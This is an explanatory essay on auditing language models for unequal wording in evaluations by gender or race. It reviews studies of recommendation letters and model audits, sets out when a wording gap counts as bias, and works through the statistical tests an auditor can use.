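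Fletcher, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Language Differences by Race in the Narrative Section*, had a larger sample, 2,288 standardised letters for applicants in emergency medicine. They checked six categories of words and found a difference in one. Words such as "caring" and "kind" appeared in 24.9 percent of letters for Black applicants, 22.4 percent for Hispanic applicants and 16.9 percent for white applicants. After adjustment for exam scores and other factors, only the difference between Black and white applicants remained, with an odds ratio of 1.61. (An odds ratio is the odds that a word appears in one group's texts divided by the odds in the other's, so 1 means no difference.)

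The experiments with "Pat" showed that praise for kindness can make people seem less competent, but only when the speaker doesn't mention competence. In the study by Fletcher and colleagues, the letters for Black applicants were as likely as the others to contain words such as "outstanding", though the researchers still worry that kind words may take the place of professional ones. They didn't count doubt raisers, so their study has little bearing on faint praise itself.

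*Evaluation of bias and gender/racial concordance based on sentiment analysis* (Bhanvadia, Radha Saseendrakumar and colleagues, 2024) examines 2,037 evaluations of medical students on their hospital placements. A program scored each one from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Male and female students got almost identical average scores. For race, the notes to the results describe a comparison of student and evaluator pairs of the same race with pairs of different races. That comparison can't show whether evaluators wrote more coolly about Black students, of whom there were only 13.

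This program is also poor at detecting faint praise. Bhanvadia and colleagues note that it counts "good" and even "okay" as positive, although these words often don't signal a good rating in a medical evaluation. It scored only 41 evaluations as negative, and those mostly contained remarks such as "limited interaction", meaning that the doctor had hardly met the student. The scores also didn't predict who would get honours. If the program counts both an evaluator's warmest and coolest praise as positive, it could miss a gap between groups.

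Differences in method probably explain a good part of the disagreement. Madera's coders read whole sentences, while the medical studies mostly counted words. A program that counts individual words might well treat "superstar" and "solid" as praise in the sentence about the woman who was unlikely to become a superstar. Checking only whether a word appears can also hide differences in how often it is used. Trix and Psenka found standout adjectives in similar shares of women's and men's letters (58 and 63 percent), but among the letters that had any, those for men averaged 2.0 and those for women 1.5. Fletcher and colleagues recorded only whether a word from each category appeared at least once, so they would have missed a difference like this.

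Word lists can also hide differences that cancel out. Bernstein, Macy and colleagues (2021), in *Novel Measures Reveal Subtle Gender Bias in Academic Job Recommendations*, give the example of letters that call women creative more often and men innovative more often, which leaves the total unchanged. In 2,206 letters for posts in particle physics and social science, the usual lists showed no bias against women. When they searched all the words in the letters, they found eleven terms of endorsement in physics that differed by gender. Nine of these favoured men, but "brilliant" appeared in 8.6 percent of letters for women and 3.4 percent of letters for men. In social science, twelve of sixteen such terms favoured women.

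The results depend on the field as well as the method, so there may be no single answer for all letters. They vary even within medicine. *Letters of Recommendation by High School Counselors in Selective College Admissions* describes a study of 2,624 radiology letters in which male and senior doctors used words about confidence and leadership more often for white and Asian applicants than for Black and Latino ones.

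The format may matter too. Writers of emergency medicine letters have a 350-word limit and are asked to explain the ratings given elsewhere on the form. Fletcher and colleagues suggest this leaves less room for biased language. Referees may also have become more careful since the 1990s. None of these studies tested either explanation.

### Readers of model-written text

Very little of this evidence comes from people reading text written by a model. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* compared letters that ChatGPT wrote for male and female applicants in orthopaedic surgery. It found no significant difference in length and only subtle differences in a few categories, such as pronouns and words about helping others. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear whether application reviewers would notice or care.

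The results from human letters probably apply best to letters that a model drafted and a professor signed, because readers assume the professor wrote them and have the usual reasons to wonder why the praise is so faint. A student who knows that a model wrote her feedback may dismiss it, or she may take it more seriously because she assumes a machine has no reason to be polite. None of the experiments described here tested either possibility, and the professors in Madera's study had no reason to think a machine had written the letter.

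Madera and colleagues varied only the candidate's gender, so they also left race untested, and they did not test the word "commendable". A direct test would put "commendable" or "excellent" into an otherwise strong evaluation, tell some readers that a teacher wrote it and others that a model did, and ask them to choose whom to admit or interview. It would need many more readers than earlier studies had. In Madera's experiment, faint praise lowered ratings by 0.26 points. If the true effect on a seven-point rating were that size, a study would need about 330 readers for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Madera and colleagues had 59 for faint praise and 57 for the control.

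## When unequal wording counts as bias

Suppose that a model calls girls' essays "a commendable effort" more often than boys' essays, and that the phrase lowers readers' opinions a little, as the experiments on recommendation letters suggest it may. This doesn't yet make the model biased. The girls may have written weaker essays, or they may have asked for gentle comments. Anyone who wants to call the evaluations biased needs an argument with four premises:

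1. The work is the same.
2. The wording changes because of the person's group.
3. The changed wording conveys a lower opinion or leaves out useful information.
4. No relevant need of the person justifies the change.

If all four premises are true, the evaluation is biased. Many researchers require less evidence to call wording biased. HELM, a large set of tests for language models, defines social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice", so almost any unequal wording would count. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, quote this definition as typical of the field. They reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests and found that 32 assume a fair model would treat all groups identically. They object that treating groups differently is sometimes right. For example, a clothing shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for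 a baseball cap. The third and fourth premises allow for such cases.

### Testing the premises

When evaluations are of different work, a difference in wording may simply reflect a difference in the work. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. Women got the top score more often than men, as did Black and Hispanic applicants compared with white ones, though the estimates were imprecise. When the researchers combined the top two scores, white applicants did better. They couldn't tell whether the model favoured some groups or those groups had better applicants, so they ran an experiment in which they changed the names.

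A model may also write a soft evaluation of a girl's essay because it is soft with everyone, not because she is a girl. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, had 18 models answer survey questions in the role of ordinary people. They compared the answers with those of real respondents on six kinds of benevolence, such as reluctance to cause harm. In 83 of the 108 combinations of model and category, the model's answers were kinder or more socially acceptable than people's. The difference was small and came mostly from post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But Li and colleagues studied survey answers, not feedback, and found no clear shift in the category they call "emotional softening". If models do soften their feedback but do so equally for everyone, the second premise is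 false. To check this, *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) compares the effect of changing a student's gender with the variation between repeated runs on the same unchanged essays.

The third premise excludes harmless word swaps. Suppose the label "female" makes a model write "clear" wherever it would otherwise write "lucid". The work is the same and the label causes the change, but the girls lose nothing by it. The swap still shows that the model responds to the label, which is a good reason to check its other words. It can be hard to tell which swaps are harmless, though. A thesaurus might list "commendable" and "excellent" together, but a teacher might still hear a difference.

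A gap can be too small to notice in any one evaluation and still count as bias. If a model writes "a commendable effort" in 31 percent of girls' evaluations and 30 percent of boys', then among 10,000 girls, about 100 more would get the phrase than if the model had treated them as boys. The small gap would not make the phrase any milder for those girls. The third premise would be false if the label instead changed every girl's evaluation so slightly that no reader thought any less of her, for example by removing one "very" per page. The size of a gap matters a great deal for deciding what to fix first, but much less for deciding whether the gap is unfair.

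Under the fourth premise, a model isn't biased for doing what a student asked. If a girl asks for gentle feedback, the model can reasonably write "the argument needs more support" instead of "the argument fails". But her request probably doesn't justify leaving out the problem with her argument, and it doesn't justify softer comments for other girls who didn't ask. To find out whether a request explains a difference, a researcher can put the same request in both the boy's and the girl's prompts. If both then get gentle comments but only the boy's mention the flaw, the request doesn't explain the difference.

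Some labels make this harder because they may indicate a need. For instance, a student still learning English might benefit from simpler comments. FutureEd asks when helpful personalization becomes harmful stereotyping, and teachers disagree on the answer. A model can also err by ignoring a difference that matters. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models do this because they fall back on a simple rule of fairness, not because they can't recognize the difference.

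### Counterfactual fairness

The first two premises resemble a definition that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision about a person is *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. In symbols:

> P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the person's group, a is the group she belongs to, and a′ is any other group. X is everything else on record about her, x is the values of X, and U is the background factors that nobody observed. Ŷ is the model's output, y is one possible output, and the arrow means "set to". The left side is the probability that this girl gets the output y, and the right side is the probability that she would have got y had she been a boy. The two must be equal for every y. For example, if she has a 70 percent chance of getting a mark of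 16 out of 20, her chance as a boy must also be 70 percent.

The formula is stricter than a comparison of matched pairs, because changing a person's group may also change other facts about her. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer overcharges them even if it never asks about race. The formula detects this because a driver of another race might have bought a blue car and paid less. A matched pair that changed only the stated race would leave the car red and show no difference.

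A model that ignored students' names but marked them down for using a dialect would pass any test that only swapped names. Hiding the group from the model is also difficult. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from teachers' applications, but a simple statistical program could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what was left.

But to apply the stricter test to a girl's essay, a researcher would have to know what she would have written if she had grown up as a boy, and nobody knows that. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that the definition means little until someone chooses which imaginary worlds to compare. The matched pair is usually the more sensible choice for essay feedback, because the student needs comments on the essay she wrote.

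The definition is also hard to apply to free text. Rickman points out that it works well for outputs that are easy to compare, such as insurance premiums. When y is a whole paragraph, the model will rarely write the same one twice, so a researcher can't estimate its probability by counting. And if the probabilities had to match for every possible paragraph, even a harmless swap of "lucid" for "clear" would make the model count as unfair.

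Researchers therefore use simpler measures than a comparison of the full texts. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) lists several, including one that finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The two fictional evaluations that began "An excellent essay" and "A commendable essay" each have 16 words, counting numbers as words, and share 14 of them, an overlap of 87.5 percent. But "An excellent essay" and "A superb essay", followed by the same sentences, would also overlap by 87.5 percent, so the measure can't distinguish a possible slight from a synonym.

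A program can also score how positive each text is. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019) compares the scores for two groups by calculating how far, on average, one set would have to move to match the other. This method ignores harmless rewording, but it may also ignore faint praise, since "commendable" and "excellent" are both positive. The scoring program can itself be biased. Rickman tried three such programs on pairs of care records that differed only in gender and rejected one because it gave the male and female versions significantly different scores.

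### Unequal portrayal and unequal treatment

Researchers divide the harm that biased text can do into two kinds, a distinction that *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) traces to 2017 work by Barocas and colleagues. According to *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), *representational harm* occurs when someone is portrayed in a negative, stereotypical, denigrating or unfair way because of their identity. *Allocational harm* occurs when resources, opportunities or services are distributed unfairly.

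If a model keeps praising girls for effort and boys for ability, it portrays girls unfairly even if nobody acts on the evaluations. If a teacher relies on those evaluations and puts fewer girls in the top class, the girls also lose an opportunity. Rickman notes that a care summary can do both kinds of harm. A summary that plays down a woman's health problems describes her inaccurately, and a manager who relies on it may give her less help.

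Feedback is a special case because the comments are themselves a service. If a girl gets three kind sentences about her essay and a boy gets a list of things to fix, he has received more teaching, even if no one else ever reads the comments. Leaving out useful information can therefore be an allocational harm in itself, which is why it is listed separately from a lower opinion in the third premise.

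A researcher can often find unfair portrayal by reading the texts, but to show that someone lost a job or a service, she usually has to find out how people used those texts. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* reports that researchers rarely measure such real-world consequences.

### Whether extra praise is a benefit

If a model praises girls more than boys, the girls sometimes have nothing to complain about. If they get the same criticism and the same marks as boys, with a little more warmth, they probably lose nothing. The boys may have a complaint, though, since the four premises apply to them in the same way.

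But the extra praise may replace more useful feedback. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that teachers, especially white teachers, tend to overpraise minority students and hold back serious criticism for fear of seeming racist. Students treated this way may enjoy the praise but learn less.

Monica Biernat, M.J. Tocci and Joan Williams studied the performance reviews of 234 junior lawyers at a Wall Street law firm, about 35 percent of them women. *Inconsistent evaluations may affect promotion of women in law firms* (2011) reports that women's reviews contained significantly more words such as "excellent" and "stellar" than men's. But the firm based promotions on numerical ratings. About 14 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women scored above 4.5 out of 5, roughly the level needed to become a partner. Men whose reviews had more positive words also had higher ratings, but there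 was no such relationship for women.

According to ABA Journal's *Study Finds Disconnect Between Numbers and Narratives in Associate Job Reviews*, the researchers thought it more likely that stereotypes had lowered the women's ratings than that the senior lawyers were trying to soften low ratings. They doubted the second explanation because the junior lawyers had no direct access to the comments.

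The study doesn't prove this, because the men's and women's work may have differed in quality. The gap in top ratings also depends on very few people, since 5 percent of the women is about four. The lack of a link between the women's praise and their ratings is stronger evidence, because even if their work was weaker on average, one would expect the better lawyers among them to get both warmer words and higher ratings.

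Praise can also be unwelcome when it comes with poor treatment. In an experiment reported in *Power and the creation of patronizing environments* (2005), a powerful man praised some participants highly while giving them an undesirable position. They were angry, and the women then performed worse while the men performed better. The result doesn't show that praise alone does harm.

The most detailed evidence about favourable treatment by language models comes from judgements of blame. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) is named after people's well-known tendency to rate women more favourably than men. The researchers collected 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, with the writer and the other person each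 a man in two and a woman in two. Four models then judged whether the writer was at fault.

The verdict changed with the person's gender in 5 to 19 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. Of these changes, 64 to 73 percent favoured women, whereas random changes would favour each gender about equally often. Llama-3.1-70B changed its verdict in a woman's favour 1,714 times and against her 631 times. Sharma and colleagues point out that each verdict can look reasonable on its own, so the pattern appears only across many matched cases.

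The models were more lenient towards women who wrote the posts, but the other person's gender had a larger effect. When that person was a woman, the odds that the model blamed the writer were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high. In one post, the writer had refused to move near a partner's university because of the cost. All four models sided with the writer when both were men, but three blamed him when the partner was a woman. Changing one person's gender also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one, which could explain part of the effect. But when Sharma and colleagues looked only at posts that weren't about romance, all four models still blamed the writer more if the other person was a woman.

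Favouring one person therefore meant blaming another. When the models rated the other person on a ten-point scale, they gave women slightly more sympathy than men in the same situation, but also rated them as more vulnerable and less in control. These differences were small, mostly under half a point. But if a model takes a woman's side because it rates her as less able to look after herself, its support is not purely favourable to her.

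### Models that score women and minorities higher

Another objection is that language models often give women and minorities higher scores, so any bias must run the other way. The usual evidence is the second part of the study by Gaebler and colleagues, often called the Wharton audit. For each of the 801 applicants, the researchers changed names, pronouns and similar details to make eight versions of the application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. The models wrote a summary of each candidate and then gave a hiring score from 1 to 5.

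Across the eight models, women scored moderately higher than men. Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally scored higher than white candidates, though the gaps were smaller for the two Mistral models. In further tests on GPT-3.5, the pattern remained when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that post-training intended to remove bias may have caused the gaps. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* says the differences are often just a few percentage points and warns against treating them as a "fairness fix".

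A larger audit found a similar pattern in most newer models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to answer yes or no to candidates who differed only in name. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, answered yes for white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than for Black-sounding ones, and for men 1.9 points more often than for women. None of the later models significantly favoured white-sounding names or men. Ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. But GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

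These results are good evidence that models don't always put women and minorities at a disadvantage, but they don't show that models always favour them. GPT-3.5 favoured women and minorities in the Wharton audit and white men in the later one, perhaps because the audits used different model versions, jobs and answer formats. The direction also varies among recent models. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, gave ten models sentences that a child might write about dolls, action figures and similar subjects, and asked them to imagine the writer. Two models more often imagined a girl writing a "boyish" sentence than a boy writing a "girlish" one, three did the opposite, and five showed no significant difference.

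A higher score doesn't mean better wording. The Wharton researchers had the models write a summary of every candidate but analysed only the hiring scores, so a woman could have received a 5 and a lukewarm summary without the analysis showing it. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the models answered only "yes" or "no".

*Feedback or Filtering?*, a conference paper from March 2026, gives some evidence that a model can raise a student's score while its comments engage less with what the student has to say. Three models scored 652 short pieces of adolescent writing, first with no information about the writer and then with details such as race, gender and sexual orientation. Scores were higher overall with the details, but the models' explanations focused less on emotional insight and more on grammar and structure. One blunt remark was praised as honest when the writer was anonymous, but criticized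 for seeming disengaged when the model had details about the writer. The paper compares identified writers with anonymous ones, so it can't show that one group fared worse than another.

At the law firm, women received warmer comments but lower ratings. A model could do the reverse, giving a girl 17 out of 20 for "a commendable effort" and a boy 16 for the same essay while calling it "excellent". The boy could fairly complain about the mark and the girl about the comment, because being favored in one doesn't correct the unfairness in the other. Gao and colleagues similarly regard a preference for either group in hiring as unfair.

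### What an auditor must show

Before an auditor describes a difference in wording as bias, she should show that it appears when only the group signal changes. The difference should also be larger than the variation between repeated runs on the same input. If it meets both conditions, she should report it as a lexical asymmetry caused by the group signal.

To go further, she needs evidence about what the wording means. She could show both versions to readers who don't know which group each one describes, and ask how good they think the work is. For a phrase such as "a commendable effort", she should show them the whole sentences the model wrote. If she suspects that one version leaves out useful information, she could count the specific problems and suggestions in each.

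A researcher must also look for an innocent reason for the unequal wording, such as a request for gentle comments or a need relevant to the task, and check that the change in wording meets that request or need. She doesn't have to show that the model or its developers meant harm, since a student who gets less useful feedback because of her gender is worse off whether or not anyone intended it.

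## Testing whether one word is used unequally

To test whether a model calls girls' essays "commendable" more often than boys', an auditor has to collect comparable evaluations and calculate how easily chance could have produced the gap between them. The arithmetic is simple, but deciding how much independent evidence the evaluations provide is harder. Depending on where they came from, 600 evaluations can provide as much evidence as 600 independent observations or fewer than 60.

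### Designing the comparison

The auditor should choose the word before she reads any evaluations. If she reads them first and tests whichever word looks most unequal, she will probably find a "significant" difference even when the label has no effect, because a few of the thousands of words in the texts will differ a lot by chance. She also has to decide in advance whether to count "commendably", "I commend you", and cases where the evaluation quotes the word from the student's essay.

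Longer evaluations give any word more chances to appear. Suppose a model uses "commendable" in 10 percent of its 100-word evaluations. If the word is equally likely to appear anywhere in the text, it will appear in nearly 15 percent of 150-word evaluations (1 − 0.9^1.5 = 0.146). A label that only made the model write more could therefore seem to have changed the model's vocabulary. The simplest remedy is to request the same length in every prompt and check the lengths of the evaluations. If they still differ, the auditor can adjust for length, but she should also report the unadjusted gap, since students who get longer evaluations see the word more often.

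The prompts should be identical apart from the group signal. The signal needs more than one wording, because the model may be reacting to a quirk of the sentence rather than to the group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of signalling a user's group to seven models. When the signal was a name, the study used five names for each group and five phrases to put them in, and drew three outputs from every prompt at temperature 1.0.

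Drawing several outputs is a better way to get steadier results than lowering the temperature. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, shows why with an example that uses true-or-false questions. At a temperature of 1, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At a temperature of 0, each chance becomes exactly 0 or 1. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce.

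### Names are a weaker signal than labels

A prompt can state a student's group, as in "The student is female," or only suggest it with a name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of cue matters. The researchers sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice about health, pay and the law, and signalled the user's group with a label, a first name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. They also asked the models to infer the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3 percent of the time from a label, but only 8.6 to 35.6 percent from a name, depending on the list the names came from.

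The advice followed the same pattern. Adding a typically Black name changed the models' answers in almost the same way as adding a typically white one (a correlation of about 0.99). For labels the correlation was about 0.89, which allows a larger difference between the groups. So when an auditor swaps names and finds no difference, the model may treat the groups alike, or it may not have linked the names to the groups.

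Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, had models score job interview transcripts from 100 Indian and 100 UK-based job seekers, after replacing names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. The Indian transcripts still scored lower. GPT-4o's median hireability rating was 2.75 out of 5 for the Indian candidates and 3.25 for the UK group. Part of the gap may reflect experience, because the Indian candidates were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older.

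Rao and colleagues then added names to 50 of the Indian transcripts. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of male or female, North or South Indian, and upper or lower caste, and GPT-4o scored all 400. Region and caste made no significant difference to any of the four qualities it scored. Gender had a small effect on hireability (p = 0.031) and on the general impression the candidate made (p = 0.034), but neither effect held up in follow-up comparisons, and they conclude that names alone had no significant effect.

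That conclusion is reasonable for caste and region but less secure for gender. In its usual form, the study's follow-up test ignores that the scores come in sets from the same transcript, so it can miss an effect that the main analysis found. On the other hand, the study tested four qualities, and a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence when there were several chances to get a value that low. The scoring prompt also told the model not to speculate about the candidate's identity, which may have weakened any effect of the names. The study measured only scores, so it doesn't show whether the names would change the words a model uses.

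Other work also finds smaller effects for names. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 ranked applicants for medical residencies. It favoured Black and Hispanic applicants in several specialties when the résumé stated their race, but showed much less bias when only the surname suggested it. Names can still matter in some tasks. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence by choosing between two first names. Over 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were white, popular, older and less stereotypically male. But the models' only task was to choose a name, whereas in an essay prompt the name is one word among hundreds.

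Labels give the clearest test of whether a model can respond to a group, but few real users write "I am a Black male" before asking for advice. Names are more realistic, but they also carry other information, such as social class, and *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test set for bias, points out that they can't reliably convey age or socio-economic status. The choice of signal can reverse the result. Tonneau and colleagues calculate that an audit using only one kind of signal would have got the direction of the racial gap wrong in 32 percent of cases, if the direction most signals agreed on is taken as correct. They recommend using several signals and reporting each separately, which seems right for tests of wording too.

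### A worked example with 1,200 essays

Suppose an auditor takes 1,200 different essays and assigns them at random to two groups. For group A the prompt includes "The student is female", and for group B it includes "The student is male". The model writes one evaluation of each essay. Because the assignment is random, the essays in the two groups should be about equally good. All the figures are invented:

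| | Contains "commendable" | Doesn't contain it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 510 | 600 |
| Group B | 60 | 540 | 600 |

The word appears in 15 percent of group A's evaluations and 10 percent of group B's. The odds are 90 to 510 in group A, or 0.176, and 60 to 540 in group B, or 0.111. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.59.

Another 1,200 essays would give a slightly different ratio, so the auditor needs a range. She works with logarithms because odds ratios of 2 and 0.5 are equally large differences in opposite directions, and their logarithms are equally far from zero. The logarithm of 1.59 is 0.463. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is the square root of 1/90 + 1/510 + 1/60 + 1/540, which is 0.178. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 0.114 to 0.811. Converting back from logarithms gives a 95 percent confidence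 interval of 1.12 to 2.25, which excludes 1, the value for no difference.

The *chi-squared test* compares these counts with the ones she would expect if the label made no difference. Overall, 150 of the 1,200 evaluations contain the word, so she would expect 75 in each group with it and 525 without. Every count in the table is 15 away from its expected value. She squares each difference, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

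> 15²/75 + 15²/75 + 15²/525 + 15²/525 = 6.86

The corresponding p-value is about 0.009. If the label had no effect, about 9 in 1,000 such experiments would show a gap at least this large in either direction. The p-value isn't the probability that the model is fair, which would also depend on how plausible a difference was before the experiment.

Chi-squared uses an approximation that is inaccurate when the expected counts are small, and a common rule is to switch to *Fisher's exact test* if any of them is below 5. Suppose the auditor had only 40 evaluations per group and found the word in 7 of group A's and 1 of group B's. The expected count is 4 in each group. Chi-squared gives a p-value of 0.025, which would normally count as significant. For Fisher's test, she takes the 8 evaluations that contain the word as given and calculates how often a random division of all 80 evaluations would put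 at least 7 of those 8 in the same group. This gives a p-value of 0.057, so the evidence is weaker than it appeared from the chi-squared test.

Rare words make this a common problem in language research. *Fishing for Exactness* compared the two tests on pairs of neighbouring words ending in "industry" and found very different p-values. With counts of 90 and 60, the choice of test hardly matters.

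### When both evaluations are of the same essay

Suppose instead that the auditor has 600 essays and collects matched pairs, with one evaluation of each essay under "female" and one under "male". The totals are again 90 and 60, but now she can also see how the two evaluations of each essay compare:

| | B's evaluation has the word | B's doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A's evaluation has the word | 40 | 50 |
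| A's doesn't | 20 | 490 |

The 40 essays that drew "commendable" under both labels and the 490 that drew it under neither don't help her to tell the labels apart. The other 70 do. If the label made no difference, she would expect about 35 with the word only in A's evaluation and 35 with it only in B's. She found 50 and 20. *McNemar's test* divides the squared difference between these two counts by their sum:

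> (50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) = 12.9

The p-value is about 0.0003, far smaller than before, although the word appears just as often. The evidence is stronger because some essays tend to get the word whichever label the student has. If the two evaluations of each essay were independent, only about 9 essays would have the word in both, and about 132 would have it in just one. The same difference of 30 would then give a test statistic of 900/132, or 6.8, almost the same as the ordinary chi-squared result. Because 40 essays have the word in both evaluations, there is much less unexplained variation to obscure the difference.

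The auditor should use McNemar's test because her texts are matched, not because it gives a smaller p-value. An ordinary chi-squared test would ignore the matching and treat the essays as 1,200 unrelated ones. Miller recommends the equivalent for comparing two models on the same questions, and calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra data.

### Why twenty evaluations of one essay aren't twenty essays

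Essays are harder to get than model evaluations, so an auditor may collect many evaluations of a few essays. Suppose she has only 60 essays, labels 30 "female" and 30 "male", and draws 20 evaluations of each essay. She again has 600 texts per group, and "commendable" appears in 90 of the "female" texts and 60 of the "male" texts.

Repeated evaluations of the same essays are much weaker evidence than evaluations of different essays. The research in some essays might be so careful that the model calls it "commendable" in half of its evaluations. If chance put two or three of these essays in group A, they could supply most of the 30 extra evaluations that use the word. Generating more evaluations of the same essays would only confirm that the model tends to use the word for them, without showing that the label has any effect.

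The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures how much more alike two outputs from the same document are than two from different documents. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if all the outputs from a document agree. From it one can calculate the *design effect*, a correction from survey research. With n outputs per document:

> design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

This example assumes that ρ is 0.1. Dividing 600 by 2.9 gives 207, so each group's 600 evaluations provide about as much information as 207 independent ones. The chi-squared value shrinks by the same factor, from 6.86 to about 2.4, and the p-value rises from 0.009 to about 0.12, so an auditor who forgot the correction would report a clear difference that her data don't support. The confidence interval for the odds ratio widens to between 0.88 and 2.87.

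A correlation of 0.1 is also fairly low. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) collected 2,400 answers to 120 requests such as "Who's the best real estate agent in Warsaw?", with 20 answers per request from four models. The correlation for whether an answer named a person was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge each of 250 answers to reasoning questions ten times under three prompts. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 on the half-right, half-wrong part of their sample, so ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A verdict on whether an answer is correct is probably more stable than the choice of one adjective, so the correlation for "commendable" may be lower than these figures.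 An auditor can estimate it from her own data.

The outputs from one document count as at most 1/ρ independent texts, no matter how many she draws, where ρ is the correlation between those outputs. If ρ is 0.1, the limit is 10. Twenty outputs then count as 6.9 independent texts and a hundred count as 9.2, so the last eighty add only 2.3.

The corrected test can still raise too many false alarms when there are few documents. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, gives a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, or groups of related observations. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed for a 5 percent false alarm rate has a rate of 8 to 12 percent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) shows in simulations that accurate intervals need adjustments for both the number of clusters and the effective number of texts.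 A simple way to make both adjustments is to calculate the share of each essay's 20 evaluations that contain the word, then compare the 30 shares in group A with the 30 in group B using an ordinary t-test. In the example, the p-value is about 0.13.

The correction assumes that each essay has only one label. If the auditor instead drew 20 evaluations of every essay under each label, an essay whose evaluations often used the word would raise both groups' counts, and the design effect would make her result look weaker than it is. For each essay, she should calculate the share of evaluations that use the word under each label, subtract one share from the other, and test whether the differences average zero. She would still want many essays, because the label may affect how often the word is used for some essays and not for others.

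### Counting texts or counting words

So far each evaluation has counted once, however often it contains "commendable". *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) used the same method, tracking the share of podcast episodes that contained "delve" and other words ChatGPT favours. The alternative is to count every occurrence, as *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) did for messages about climate policy that models wrote for men and for women. In that paper's invented example, "driven" makes up 25 of 500 adjectives in the men's messages and 10 of 600 in the women's. Islam adds one to each count, to avoid dividing by zero when a word is missing from one group, and reports an odds ratio of 2.47, but the figures give 2.93.

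Counting occurrences can reveal differences that the first method misses, as it did in the medical school letters, but words cluster, so their occurrences aren't independent. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, gives the example of "simon" in Irish parliamentary debates, a name that may come up many times in one debate and never in the next. In an evaluation, a model that calls the research "commendable" in the first paragraph may well repeat the word in its closing summary, because each new word depends on the words already there.

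Suppose 60 evaluations in each group contain the word. In group B, it appears once in each of the 60. In group A, it appears once in 55 of them and seven times in each of five long ones, which makes 90 occurrences against 60. If each group's texts total 120,000 words, a chi-squared test on occurrences gives a p-value of about 0.014. Yet the same number of evaluations contain the word in both groups, and the whole difference comes from the five long ones.

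Regression lets an auditor use the full counts and adjust for length at the same time. *Poisson regression* is the basic version for counts:

> log(expected count) = b₀ + b₁ × group + log(length)

Group is 1 for A and 0 for B. Raising e to the power b₁ gives the ratio of the two rates, 1.5 in this example if the texts are equally long. Poisson regression assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. In group A the mean is 0.15 and the variance is 0.48, about three times as large, because of the five repetitive texts. Poisson regression would give a p-value of about 0.015, while a calculation based on the actual spread of the counts gives about 0.07.

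*Negative binomial regression* adds a parameter that lets the variance exceed the mean, so it suits words that cluster. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, used it to model counts of hedges and similar words in three models' replies to 2,000 real users, adjusting for prompt and reply length. They estimated from the models' internal activity how competent each prompt made its writer seem. As this estimate went from 0 to 1, the expected number of hedges fell by 50 to 69 percent, depending on the model. The prompts differed in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that a group signal changes how much a model hedges, but the same method would work on matched prompts.

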